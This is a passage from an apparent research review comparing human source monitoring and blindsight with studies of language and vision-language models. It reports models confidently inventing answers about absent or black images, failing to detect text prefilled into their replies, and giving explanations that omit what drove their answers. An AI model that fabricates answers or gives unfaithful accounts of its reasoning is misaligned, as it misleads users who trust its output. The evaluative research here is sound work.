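Six open models were insensitive in 40% to 97% of cases across three tests of perception. They still used the images to some extent. When Zhang blurred the whole picture for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of insensitive cases fell from about 42% to 6%. Models also tended to be insensitive to the same pictures, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models.

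Six examples show how confident a model can be in such cases. Three models each answered all six questions wrongly, denying that visible objects were there, misreading colours or making other basic visual errors. Their confidence, the probability they gave their chosen word, was above 99% every time. Blurring the relevant region changed almost nothing, with a VSI below 0.01 in every case. A user who saw only the confidence would have had no reason to doubt these answers.

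A model can have a low VSI without having ignored the picture. If the image contains no spoon, blurring it should not change a correct "no" to the question of whether there is one. If the rest of the scene makes the answer clear, blurring one object may not matter either. The index also depends on how confident the model was before the blur. Suppose there are two possible answers and the blur reduces the odds of the chosen one by a factor of 2.7. If the model started at 50%, the VSI is 0.12, which counts as sensitive. If it started at 99%, the same change in the odds gives a VSI of 0.007, which counts as insensitive. Some highly confident answers may therefore have depended on the blurred region despite a low VSI.

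Zhang also argues that the models' image encoders had detected the change but the language models did not use it. On 83 images with a low VSI, probes trained on each model's encoder distinguished blurred from original pictures with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the most likely next word changed in only 2% to 11% of these cases. But the probes detected only blur. An encoder can detect that part of a picture is blurred without identifying what is there, and blur alone is no reason for a model's answer to change. Zhang had also selected the images because blur barely affected one of the models' output, so few answers would be expected to change.

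Confidence was still often useful for predicting errors, even though it does not show whether an answer came from the image. Zhang compared several signals on all 18 combinations of model and test, and confidence alone was the best on ten. For LLaVA-NeXT on a test about whether objects were present, the correct answer had higher confidence in about 85% of pairs containing one correct and one incorrect answer. On a different test, the figure for LLaVA-1.5 was 48%, no better than chance. VSI alone was the best signal in only one combination, but adding it to other signals improved predictions in seven others.

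A model's confidence sometimes reflects whether it was given an image. The models that Lan and colleagues tested had little preference between "yes" and "no" without the picture. Low confidence can therefore indicate that an answer lacks visual support, but high confidence does not rule this out, because a strong language prior can also produce it.

### How far the human and model results agree

In both people and models, confidence follows the overall support for an answer more closely than the source of that support. Participants who imagined matching stripes did not discount the part of the signal they had produced themselves. In Zhang's examples, the models were almost certain of answers that barely changed when the relevant part of the picture was blurred. Confidence therefore could not be used to identify the source of the support in either case.

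The human and model errors are less alike. The human participants were looking for stripes at the limit of what they could see, and imagery raised their confidence by less than three points. The models made mistakes about clearly visible objects with almost complete confidence. However, Zhang chose those six examples because they were extreme, whereas the human results are averages over all participants.

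The causes may also differ. People were sensitive to the real stripes, and they made errors by adding imagery to what they saw. If a model's answer stays the same when the relevant region is blurred, the model may be adding a strong prior to weak visual evidence. It may also have failed to use the evidence from that region, or misread the picture in the same way both times. Zhang's test does not distinguish these possibilities.

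A closer counterpart to the human experiments would ask a model about the source directly. Researchers could give it a passage that mentions an object, along with a picture in which the object is clear, faint or absent, and ask whether the object is in the picture. They would vary how strongly the passage suggests the object. If the passage made the model answer "yes" more often and more confidently, its source judgements would be mixing information from the passage and the picture, as people's judgements mix the two signals. If the passage affected its answers to general questions but not to this one, the model would have kept track of the source.

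## Remembering where information came from

A witness who is unsure whether she saw that a car was red or heard it from someone else usually cannot look again, so she has to judge from memory. Much of the research on reality monitoring has tested this kind of judgement. *Modulating medial prefrontal cortex activity using real-time fMRI neurofeedback* explains that it is hard to test how people separate internal from external signals as they arrive. Researchers therefore turned to memory, on the theory that telling the two apart in memory involves some of the same processes.

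Models face a similar problem in long conversations. A detail in a model's answer may come from an image, from something the user wrote, or from the model's own earlier description of the image. Unlike the witness, the model normally still has the whole conversation in its input, with labels that show who wrote each message. If it gets the source wrong, forgetting is probably not the reason.

### How people infer the source of a memory

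The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed a theory of reality monitoring in 1981, and Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay developed it into the source-monitoring framework in 1993. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* (Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues, 2023) summarises the framework's central claim that memories carry no label giving their source. People infer the source from a memory's sensory detail, its information about time and place, and any traces of the mental work that produced it. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and fewer traces of mental work than memories of imagined ones.

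Unlike the threshold model, the framework uses several cues, and each can mislead. An experiment in *Visual Imagery and False Memory for Pictures* (Stephan-Otto, Siddi and colleagues, 2017) shows how. Twenty-six people saw the names of 90 common items, half with a picture, and judged only whether each item was a vegetable. Six minutes later, in a surprise test, they saw the names again and had to say whether each had come with a picture.

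Suppose one participant read the word "apron" without a picture and effortlessly imagined a blue striped apron. Six minutes later, her memory of it has colour and shape, and it has the right setting because she was looking at the screen when she imagined it. Since the image took no effort, she has hardly any memory of creating it. All the evidence she has suggests that she saw a picture, so she answers that she did.

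On average, participants falsely remembered a picture for 9.5 of the 45 items that had none, and correctly remembered one for 25.4 of the 45 that did. About 27% of their reports of a picture were therefore false. Some of the false reports were probably guesses, since participants also failed to report almost 20 of the real pictures. False reports took longer than correct ones (1.86 seconds compared with 1.58), which could reflect either guessing or a harder inference.

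Stephan-Otto and colleagues also looked for signs that imagery had caused the errors. When people prone to visual imagery read words that they later remembered as pictures, a visual area at the back of the brain was more active than in people less prone to it. However, the two groups had only seven and eight people. The researchers sorted them using two questions, about seeing animals in clouds and faces in stains, which may instead measure a tendency to find figures in ambiguous shapes. They also did not ask participants whether they had pictured each item. The results are therefore consistent with the story of the apron but do not confirm it.

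### Brain regions and hallucinations

Many studies associate these judgements with the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead near the midline. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because many of them examined only this area and so cannot show that other areas matter less.

Lavallé and colleagues avoided this problem by combining only studies that had analysed the whole brain. They found nine studies, with 172 healthy participants in total, that compared memories of self-generated information with memories of information from outside. With a lenient statistical threshold, the anterior medial prefrontal cortex was more active for self-generated information, but this result was not significant after correction for the number of places tested. The only result that remained significant was one the researchers had not predicted, lower activity in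 pathways from the right thalamus, deep in the brain. Nine small studies could easily miss a real effect, so the meta-analysis is not evidence against a role for the prefrontal area. Lavallé and colleagues also cite experiments in which stimulating the area or training people to control its activity affected their reality monitoring, although the stimulation study was small.

The paracingulate sulcus, a fold in the same part of the brain, varies in length from person to person. Buda and colleagues reported in 2011 that healthy people with a reduced fold were worse at reality monitoring. *Paracingulate sulcus morphology is associated with hallucinations in the human brain* (Garrison, Fernyhough and colleagues, 2015) linked a shorter fold to hallucinations in people with schizophrenia. In *Neuroanatomical correlates of reality monitoring in patients with schizophrenia and auditory hallucinations*,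 Perret, Lavallé and colleagues (2021) gave 35 patients a reality-monitoring task and a brain scan. Those with a shorter fold did worse on the task. The three results agree, but all are correlations, and it is unclear how the shape of a fold would affect the activity of the cortex around it.

The behavioural evidence is strongest for patients who hear voices. They tend to attribute their own words or thoughts to an outside source more often than other people do. *Modality-general and modality-specific processes in hallucinations* describes considerable support for this bias in patients but mixed results for people in the general population who are prone to hallucinations. Some studies have found a similar link for visual hallucinations. Brain scans of patients are less consistent. According to *Neural Correlates of Aberrant Salience and Source Monitoring in Schizophrenia*, most studies found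 reduced medial prefrontal activity, but in one of them the patients who did worse on a verbal monitoring task had higher activity. The studies also made different comparisons. For example, some compared reality monitoring with a control task, while others compared correct with mistaken attributions.

This research gives reasonable support to the idea that poor source monitoring contributes to some hallucinations. It is less useful for explaining Anton syndrome, because the studies tested healthy people and people with schizophrenia, and mostly concerned voices and words.

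### A word-pair test for language models

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a human memory task for six open models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and the other two were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. The task used only text, so it concerns source monitoring in general rather than the use of images.

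In some trials, the model received two words, such as "needle" and "thread", and had to repeat the second. In others, the second word was blank, and the model had to make one up. In every trial, the model then rated how closely related the words were, labeled the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, the models judged the source immediately. All six identified all their own words correctly. This required little memory, because the blank was still in a recent message. Results for supplied words varied more. Llama 3.3 was right 94.4% of the time when it did everything in one reply, and every time when the steps were spread over four turns. The smallest Gemma model scored 47.9% in the four-turn version.

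Some of these errors began before the model judged the source. Models sometimes wrote a different word instead of repeating the supplied one, an error Ranjan and colleagues call a reading hallucination. If a model replaces "thread" with "pin" and then says it generated the word, its answer is scored as wrong, though it is arguably right about "pin". Misreading was the best predictor of a wrong attribution in this experiment.

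The smallest Gemma model's results show that misreading and misattribution can also occur separately. In the one-reply version, the model miscopied 63% of the supplied words but correctly attributed all 53 that it copied accurately. In the four-turn version, it miscopied only 10% but correctly attributed just 53.5% of the words it copied accurately, little better than chance. A test that counted only wrong attributions would not distinguish these two failures.

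### What happens after a delay

The second experiment was closer to the human task. A model first worked through 10 or 20 word pairs without judging their sources. It then received the first word of each pair and had to indicate whether the second word had been supplied. In half of the 4,800 conversations, the model also received feedback on whether its previous response was correct.

The advantage for self-generated words was now reversed. Across all conditions, models were right about 66.4% of supplied words and 47.6% of their own, but these overall figures don't show the large effect of feedback.

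| | Supplied words, correct | Own words, correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the reversal fits the source-monitoring framework, since people remember perceived items in richer detail. But for a text model, supplied and self-generated words have no obvious difference in sensory detail. A bias towards answering "external" is a simpler explanation for the figures. A model that always gave this answer would be right about every supplied word and wrong about all of its own. Without feedback, the models gave it for 76% of supplied words, but also for 62% of their own. One Gemma model came close to always answering "external", misattributing all of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations.

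On average, feedback reduced this bias without making the models better at telling the two kinds of word apart. They now answered "external" for 57% of supplied words and 43% of their own, a gap of 13 points, compared with 15 before. Individual models reacted very differently, which the researchers measured with a standard index of discrimination:

d′ = z(share of own words called "internal") − z(share of supplied words called "internal")

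The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that cannot tell the words apart has a d′ of 0, whatever its bias. Without feedback, most models scored near 0. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of 2.01 in the shorter conversations, equivalent to about 84% correct for an unbiased judge. With feedback, its score rose to 2.28.

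The smallest Gemma model's score fell to −0.95 with feedback. A model with no information about the source would score around 0, so a clearly negative score means the model partly distinguished the words by source but tended to give each the wrong label. Feedback disrupted how the model turned its information about the source into an answer.

Misreading does not explain the failures after a delay. Without feedback, models gave the right answer for 79.1% of the supplied words they had copied correctly, only slightly more than the 76.3% for all supplied words. Feedback made misreading more common, multiplying the odds by 3.7 in the shorter conversations, even though it included corrections for miscopied words.

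Confidence also stopped being a useful guide to accuracy. In the first experiment, models were more confident when they were right. After a delay, the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers in the same conversation was 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Right answers had slightly higher confidence without feedback and slightly lower confidence with it. For Llama 3.3 with feedback, the correct answer had the higher confidence in only about 34% of pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, even as its accuracy improved. This was partly because its confidence differed between the two kinds of word. Among supplied words alone, Llama's confidence became a better guide to accuracy with feedback. But a user could not know which kind of word was involved, so the overall figure is more relevant in practice.

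The models may also have failed because the first word pairs dropped out of the input before the test began. The researchers ran the models in Ollama and left the context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, at its default. Ollama's *Context length* lists defaults from about 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, depending on the computer's memory. The smallest default could have cut off the first pairs, particularly in conversations lengthened by feedback. Ranjan and colleagues do not report which length applied. A computer that could run the larger models probably had enough memory for a long context, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the length.

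### Disowning words that someone else wrote

In many programming interfaces, a user can write part of a model's reply or insert a complete earlier one, which researchers call prefilling. The transcript then wrongly labels the words as the model's, so the model must use other evidence to detect that a user wrote them.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models draw on their earlier internal states when they judge what they meant to say. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind, but prefilled its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident, Claude Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident.

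Lindsey then added a vector for bread to the model's hidden states. To find this vector, Lindsey recorded the hidden states when the model was about to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. Adding the vector while the model read the sentence, before the planted answer, made the model more likely to say that it had meant "bread". The model also invented a reason why the word had come to mind, though in one case the reason was so strange that the model took it back.

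In tests across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the vector for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the model was not simply reacting to a disturbance. Adding the vector for bread after the planted answer did not have that effect either, so the timing mattered. The model's verdict evidently depended on what its hidden states contained before the word appeared.

Lindsey interprets this as the model consulting a record of its earlier intentions. But the vector might instead have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looked like a sensible answer even without a record of an intention. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure the vector had not overwritten it. A model could pass that check and still represent the sentence as related to bread.

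Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar dependence in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer with "Haggis is". They then asked it whether someone else had written that beginning. Across five such topics, it gave a probability of 56% to 99% that someone had. When they replaced the stored internal states for the question with those from a request to describe haggis, the probability fell to 16% on one topic and below 1% on the other four. The opposite swap made the model attribute answers it had written freely to someone else.

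The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model must compare the question with the answer when it reports. Similarly, according to the framework, people work out a source when they need it. As with Lindsey's experiment, however, the comparison need not involve an intention. The model may have checked only whether the answer fit the question, and an answer about haggis fits a request to describe haggis no matter who wrote it.

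Asvin G. and Lindsey also found a sign of self-recognition that does not appear in the model's reports. The model's next-word probabilities were more concentrated when it read its own text than when it read other models' text. Part of this effect came from an internal measure of how surprising the text was, but transferring only the part of the swapped states that carried this measure did not change the model's report. The model therefore responds in at least two ways to the difference between its own text and someone else's, and only one of them affects its report.

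### Replications and criticism

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) put Lindsey's question to ten open models in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* On average, the models said they had intended the planted replies 25.3% of the time. Most criticism of Lindsey's paper has concerned another experiment, in which the model had to notice and name an added idea without a planted word to judge. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports no successes in 400 trials, although these covered only two concepts.

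Another LessWrong post, *Introspection or entropy?*, describes tests of 14 open models. Adding a vector also changed their preference between "yes" and "no" on unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, and generally made them less certain. A model that says "yes, I notice something" may therefore just be less sure of "no". This is a serious objection to the experiment on noticing ideas, but a weaker one to the result for planted words, because unrelated vectors should also have made the model less certain, yet they did not make it accept "bread".

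In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 recognised text planted in its responses as foreign in only 9% to 35% of cases when the text went against a preference it normally expressed, although it never disowned its own text in that test. Style was an important cue, and Anthropic's models were more likely to notice planted text after a different model had reworded it.

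Models also used cues that had little to do with authorship. On records of software tasks, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim the work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident, and removing the tags changed its attributions. Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of nearly everything in these records, including most of its own successes. Relying on such cues can make a model's accuracy vary from test to test.

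### Why a transcript is not enough

Human memories lack labels showing where their content came from. Conversations have speaker labels, but these record only who wrote the words. In Ranjan and colleagues' task, the model repeated each supplied word, so supplied and invented words both appeared in its own turns. To tell them apart, it had to find the right earlier message and check it for a blank. Similarly, a model's description of a photograph has the same speaker label whether a detail came from the picture or the model made it up.

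Even telling the models the source did not reliably help. In the first phase, when a model had copied a supplied word correctly, the feedback stated that the last trial had been of the "perceived" type. This written source label came one message late, and the model had to connect it to the right pair. Accuracy on supplied words was still lower with feedback than without it. Unless the text had dropped out of the input, the models had the information but did not use it properly, as with models that fail to report a missing image.

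The human and model errors have some similarities. Ranjan and colleagues took their words from an earlier human study, in which people also tended to attribute imagined words to an outside source. They were as certain when they misattributed imagined words as when they attributed them correctly. Related words encourage false memories in people, because an associated word comes to mind so easily that it leaves little trace of mental work. But in the models, related pairs were slightly easier to copy correctly and did not make source judgements less accurate.

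The prefilling experiments are the closest counterpart to human source monitoring, because the speaker label doesn't help and models infer authorship from style, how well an answer fits and whether the work succeeded. In the word-pair task, the model has a complete transcript it can quote, unlike a person who misremembers an apron. It is more like someone who has accurate notes but answers without reading them. Asking the model to quote the original message before judging would test this. If its accuracy then rose sharply, the model had been failing to look up the source, and training it to do so might be enough.

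The same test for a vision-language model would need three possible sources: the photograph, the user and the model's own description. Researchers could have a model describe many photographs and collect the descriptions that mention something absent, such as a kettle in a kitchen without one. These should be the model's own errors, since it might recognise planted ones by their style. Later in the conversation, the researchers would ask which source the kettle came from, with the photograph removed from the input in half of the trials. A model that answered correctly only when the photograph was still in the input would be checking the picture again. If it attributed the kettle to the photograph even when the photograph was still there, it would be treating its own earlier error as evidence of what the photograph showed.

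## Visual evidence that is processed but not reported

The language models in the word-pair task misreported the source of words that were probably still in their input. People can also process information without reporting it. A patient known as D.B. lost part of his right visual cortex in an operation and could no longer see anything in the left half of his visual field. In 1974 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues presented lights and shapes there and asked him to guess. He pointed to the lights with considerable accuracy, and he could tell a vertical line from a horizontal one and an X from an O if they were large enough. But he maintained he had only been guessing. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

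Several recent studies describe vision-language models that give a wrong answer about a picture even though researchers can recover the right one from the models' hidden states. Whether this resembles blindsight depends on what the model can do with that information.

### Acting on information without reporting it

Blindsight can occur even after the loss of the primary visual cortex on both sides. A patient called T.N. was completely blind after two strokes and knew it. Alan Pegna and colleagues (2005) asked him to guess the emotion on faces he could not see, and he was right about 59% of the time, against 50% by chance. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues (2008) later had him walk down a corridor with obstacles in it, and he avoided them all.

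Phillips (2021) argues that people with blindsight do see, but so faintly that they answer no when asked whether they saw anything. Under the threshold model of reality judgements, this could happen if a weak signal falls below a strict threshold for "I saw something" but still favours one of two options. What the patients experience is disputed, but in either case information from the blind field guides their guesses while their ordinary reports leave it out.

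In split-brain patients, one half of the brain can act on information that the other half lacks. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. Afterwards, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, but in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux (1978) showed a patient called P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to pick related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had received only the claw, so he explained the shovel without mentioning the snow. This is one patient's answer to a question that invited an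 explanation, but the experimenters knew why he had chosen the shovel.

People with intact brains also explain choices they did not make. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times per person, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed immediately in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% counting those who later claimed to have noticed. Some participants justified the choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

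Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. It is weak evidence of hidden processing, since participants may not have remembered the face they chose. It is better evidence that people can produce a fluent, specific reason from whatever is in front of them, and that this reason may not be the one they acted on.

### The disconnection account of Anton syndrome

In split-brain patients, vision can be disconnected from speech. One such patient, P.S., showed with his left hand that he had seen snow, but nothing he said indicated it.

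Anton proposed a similar disconnection in patients who deny their blindness, but Michel and colleagues object that these patients give no such non-verbal sign of knowing they are blind. JC, for example, tripped over his furniture. If his only problem had been a disconnected speech system, he should have moved around his house as cautiously as any other newly blind person.

Some patients do adapt, like the woman who felt for her utensils, but this doesn't prove that they are aware of their loss. Michel and colleagues point out that people with a partial loss of vision often move their eyes and head to see more of a scene. These movements can hide the loss from them by reducing the mismatch between what they expect and what they see, or reveal it if they notice that they are behaving differently.

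Another version of the account places the break between the primary visual cortex and the visual association areas, where the brain forms more complex visual representations. The association areas might then generate images of their own. This version avoids the objection about behaviour, since no part of the brain would need to register the blindness. But it predicts that patients who recover will remember their visions stopping or realise they had been imagining things, and Michel and colleagues note that patients do not specifically report either. It also doesn't explain the patients who deny their blindness without describing anything.

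### Readable, used and reportable

In models, researchers can look for a disconnection directly. Suppose they show a model a picture of an ostrich edited to have three legs and ask how many legs the ostrich has, and the model answers "two". Researchers could make three different claims about the number three, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The information is readable | A probe or lens can recover "three" from the hidden states | Train the probe on other pictures and apply it to this one |
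| The information is used | "Three" inside the model affects its answer | Change the hidden states and measure the answer |
| The information is reportable | The model can state that the picture shows three legs, or that it has evidence against "two", because it has that information | Ask the model, and check that its reply depends on the information |

D.B. used information from his blind field but could not report seeing anything there. P.S. used the snowy scene to choose the shovel, but he did not mention the scene when he spoke. In both cases, the evidence that the brain had processed the information came from the patient's behaviour, whereas most of the evidence about models comes from reading their hidden states.

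### Where models attend when they are wrong

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined which parts of a photograph a model attends to before answering a question about it. People had marked the region of each photograph that contained the evidence for the answer. In the early layers, models attended mostly to the text of the question. In the deeper layers, attention to the photograph increased and concentrated on the marked region, even when the model answered incorrectly. This pattern appeared in several families of models.

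A model could attend to the ostrich's legs without extracting the right information from them, and so still represent the ostrich as having two. The attention results therefore do not establish that the correct answer is readable.

The researchers also used the models' attention to improve their accuracy. About 100 marked examples were enough to identify the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the evidence. For each new question, they averaged the attention in those layers, removed stray points, and used the result to highlight part of the picture before asking the model again. This improved accuracy in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without any training. The models' attention evidently contains useful information about where to look. But highlighting changes the input, so the improvement doesn't show that a model already had the answer. It may have failed to extract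 a small detail from a cluttered picture the first time and succeeded once the area was highlighted.

### Reading the right answer behind a wrong one

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used 197 pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one edited to change the correct count, such as an ostrich with two legs and one with three. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both pictures.

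For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to read a number from one to nine from the hidden state at the last position in the prompt. They trained the probes on ordinary pictures for which the model had counted correctly, then applied them to errors in which the model had given the familiar number. A probe in a middle layer gave the correct number a probability of more than 50% in 49.8% of these errors by the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% of those by the 7-billion-parameter version. These figures include only layers whose probes were over 90% accurate on new ordinary pictures.

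This is reasonable evidence that the correct count is often readable, but the percentages may be too high because a case counted if only one layer qualified, and the probes' readings varied a lot from layer to layer. In one published example, they ended on a number that was neither correct nor familiar. Measuring how often the probes favoured such irrelevant numbers would indicate how many readings were noise.

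Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, found even higher rates with a different method. They asked two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. To read a traffic light's colour, for instance, they took the image tokens that covered the light and ranked "red", "green" and other colours by how well they matched each token's hidden state. A classifier combined these rankings across layers, and a separate probe checked whether the model had located the object. In 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, the two probes indicated that the model had located the object and encoded the correct answer.

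The wording of the question cannot affect these hidden states, but they could still contain expectations about the object. A token that covers a banana might match "yellow" because bananas are usually yellow, whatever colour this one is.

Veikherman and colleagues allowed for false detections by adding noise to the objects and running the probes again:

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − P(no detection) / P(no detection after noise)

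Both probabilities are for pictures that the model originally got wrong. The formula assumes that when the evidence is truly missing, the probes fail to detect it at least as often as they do after noise is added. It gives lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. These bounds depend on that assumption, and noise may not remove a false cue such as the shape of a banana.

Next, the researchers increased the text's attention to the object at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. The difference suggests that the probes detect information the model can use. However, about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, even though the researchers had supplied the object's location.

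Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, reports that the correct answer was readable in 68% to 91% of errors on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. These figures are much less convincing. Zhang used a lens to find the word that each middle layer favoured, and counted the correct answer as readable if it came first in any of a dozen or more layers. This happened in 95% to 100% of cases where the models wrongly answered "no", but in less than 5% of cases where they wrongly answered "yes". If the middle layers simply tend to favour "yes", they will appear to contain the right answer whenever that answer is "yes", so the figures may reflect this tendency rather than information from the picture.

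### Exchanging hidden states between matched pictures

To test whether the information they had read was also used, Zhou and colleagues exchanged hidden states between matched pictures.

1. They gave the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model the two-legged ostrich and the question, and recorded its preference for "three" over "two".
2. They gave it the three-legged ostrich with the same question and saved the hidden state at the last position of the prompt in every layer.
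3. They ran the two-legged ostrich again, but at one layer replaced the hidden state at that position with the saved one.
4. They let the remaining layers run and measured how far the preference had moved towards "three".

The two runs differ only in the picture, so any change in the answer must come from information about the edit in the exchanged state. The researchers exchanged states one layer at a time for all 197 pairs. Exchanges in the early and middle layers had little effect. The average movement towards the edited count was 0.067 at layer 26, 0.223 at layer 27 and 0.301 at the last of the 36 layers. Nearly all of the increase at layer 27 came from its attention step, which brings information from earlier positions into the last one.

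These effects, measured in log-odds, are small. At the last layer, the exchanged state completely determines the next word, so 0.301 is the average effect of showing the model the edited picture. This multiplies the odds of the correct count by about 1.35. If the odds had been 20 to 1 in favour of two legs, they would still be about 15 to 1.

The experiment gives causal evidence that visual information affects the answer through the last position, mostly from layer 27 onwards. Probes could often read the correct count from this position in layers where exchanging the state hardly affected the answer, so the model does not necessarily use a count that probes can read. But the null result for the middle layers applies only to the last position. The image tokens still came from the two-legged ostrich, and layer 27 could draw on them again after the exchange. The model may therefore have been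 using visual information at other positions in those layers.

Zhou and colleagues ran this test on only one model. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and a LLaVA model, they measured whether changes in the probes' readings predicted changes in the output. The relationship was again strong only in the later layers, but it is a correlation.

Zhang also exchanged hidden states and concluded that the readable answer has no causal role. Replacing a whole hidden state corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and at most one of 50 in InternVL3. However, the design made success unlikely, because each replacement state came from a question on which the model had given the same answer and been right. To correct a wrong "no", for example, Zhang inserted a state from a correct "no", which should, if anything, reinforce the error. The null result therefore gives little reason to think that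 the readable answer is unused.

### A black picture that affects the model but not its report

*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) came closest to testing whether a model can report what it has registered. Hong and Quan asked nine open models 1,000 questions each, first with the original picture and then with a completely black one, and calculated three scores.

The latent anomaly detection score (LAD) measures whether the black picture makes an admission more likely. The researchers took fixed statements such as "The image is completely black" and calculated how probable the model found each one:

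LAD = max over statements of [S(statement | black picture) − S(statement | original picture)]

S is the average log-probability per token. A question-model pair passed this stage if its LAD was above 1.5, meaning that the black picture made the tokens of at least one statement more than about 4.5 times as likely on average.

The visual necessity score (VNS) measures how much the black picture changes the probabilities of the next word. It uses the same formula as the visual sensitivity index, averaged over the 30% of positions in the response where the difference is largest. The third score, the competition score (CS), compares the model's actual response to the black picture with the admission whose likelihood rose most:

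CS = S(actual response | black picture) − S(admission | black picture)

A model's own response is nearly always more probable than a fixed sentence, even when that response is an admission, so CS was positive in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases that reached this stage. Earlier versions of the paper took a positive CS to show that the model had chosen an invented answer over an admission. They therefore classified 75.9% of all cases as "visual sycophancy", including thousands in which the model had refused to answer. The corrected version bases the last step on what the model wrote and keeps CS only as a descriptive measure.

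| Category | LAD | VNS | Response to the black picture | Share of 9,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | 1.5 or less | Not considered | Not considered | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Above 1.5 | 1.0 or less | Not considered | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Above 1.5 | Above 1.0 | Gives an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Above 1.5 | Above 1.0 | Refuses or mentions the black picture | 47.8% |

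The last category is the desired behaviour. "Visual sycophancy" is a slightly misleading name, since nobody put pressure on the models. Hong and Quan use it only for cases in which the model registers the black picture but answers anyway. Their share ranges from 14.7% to 35.8% across the VNS cut-offs Hong and Quan tried.

"Perceptual blindness" is also a doubtful label. Hong and Quan trained probes to distinguish black pictures from the originals, and in every model the probe on the best layer was at least 99% accurate. Even in Molmo2-4B, which accounts for 86% of the cases of supposed blindness, the hidden states differ when the picture is black, though the difference does little to make the model more likely to admit the problem. The probes show only that a black picture can be detected from the hidden states, and the nine models still invented answers at rates ranging from 1.1% to 99.4%.

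In the cases of visual sycophancy, the black picture changed the models' output probabilities and made a true statement about the picture more likely, yet the models gave a definite answer. Two people who did not know the scores read a sample of these responses. In 20 of the 25 cases on which they agreed, they judged that the response gave no sign that anything was wrong with the picture.

That does not show that the models could have reported it if asked. A LAD of 1.5 makes a six-token statement about 8,100 times as likely, but a statement that was extremely improbable to begin with may still be so. Asking the models directly whether the picture was black would be a better test. Hong and Quan's results do show that a model can register useless input and still invent an answer, which the missing-image tests left open. However, a black picture is easier to register than a missing one because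 it supplies image tokens.

The differences between models also fit a learned habit of answering. Visual sycophancy rose with model size in two families, from 25.5% to 40.1% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 34.3% to 48.0% in Llama 3.2. In the newer Qwen3-VL, it was below 4% at both sizes. Hong and Quan suspect that changes in the later stages of training explain the lower rate, but they could not separate these changes from other differences between the generations.

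### Whether explanations name what drove the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, and a user may assume that a visual detail mentioned there helped cause the answer. P.S.'s explanation about the chicken shed is a reason to be cautious about that assumption, as are the reasoning traces that models write about images they never received.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests whether models' explanations mention the objects that affect their answers. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from each picture and measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed. They then correlated the size of the change with whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. If explanations reflect what drives the answers, they should mention an object more often when removing it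 causes a large change. The researchers tested eight open models on about 5,300 pairs of pictures from two datasets.

| | Model answers, then explains | Model reasons, then answers |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, questions that need general knowledge | 0.303 | 0.200 |
| SNLI-VE, whether a picture supports a statement | 0.264 | 0.129 |

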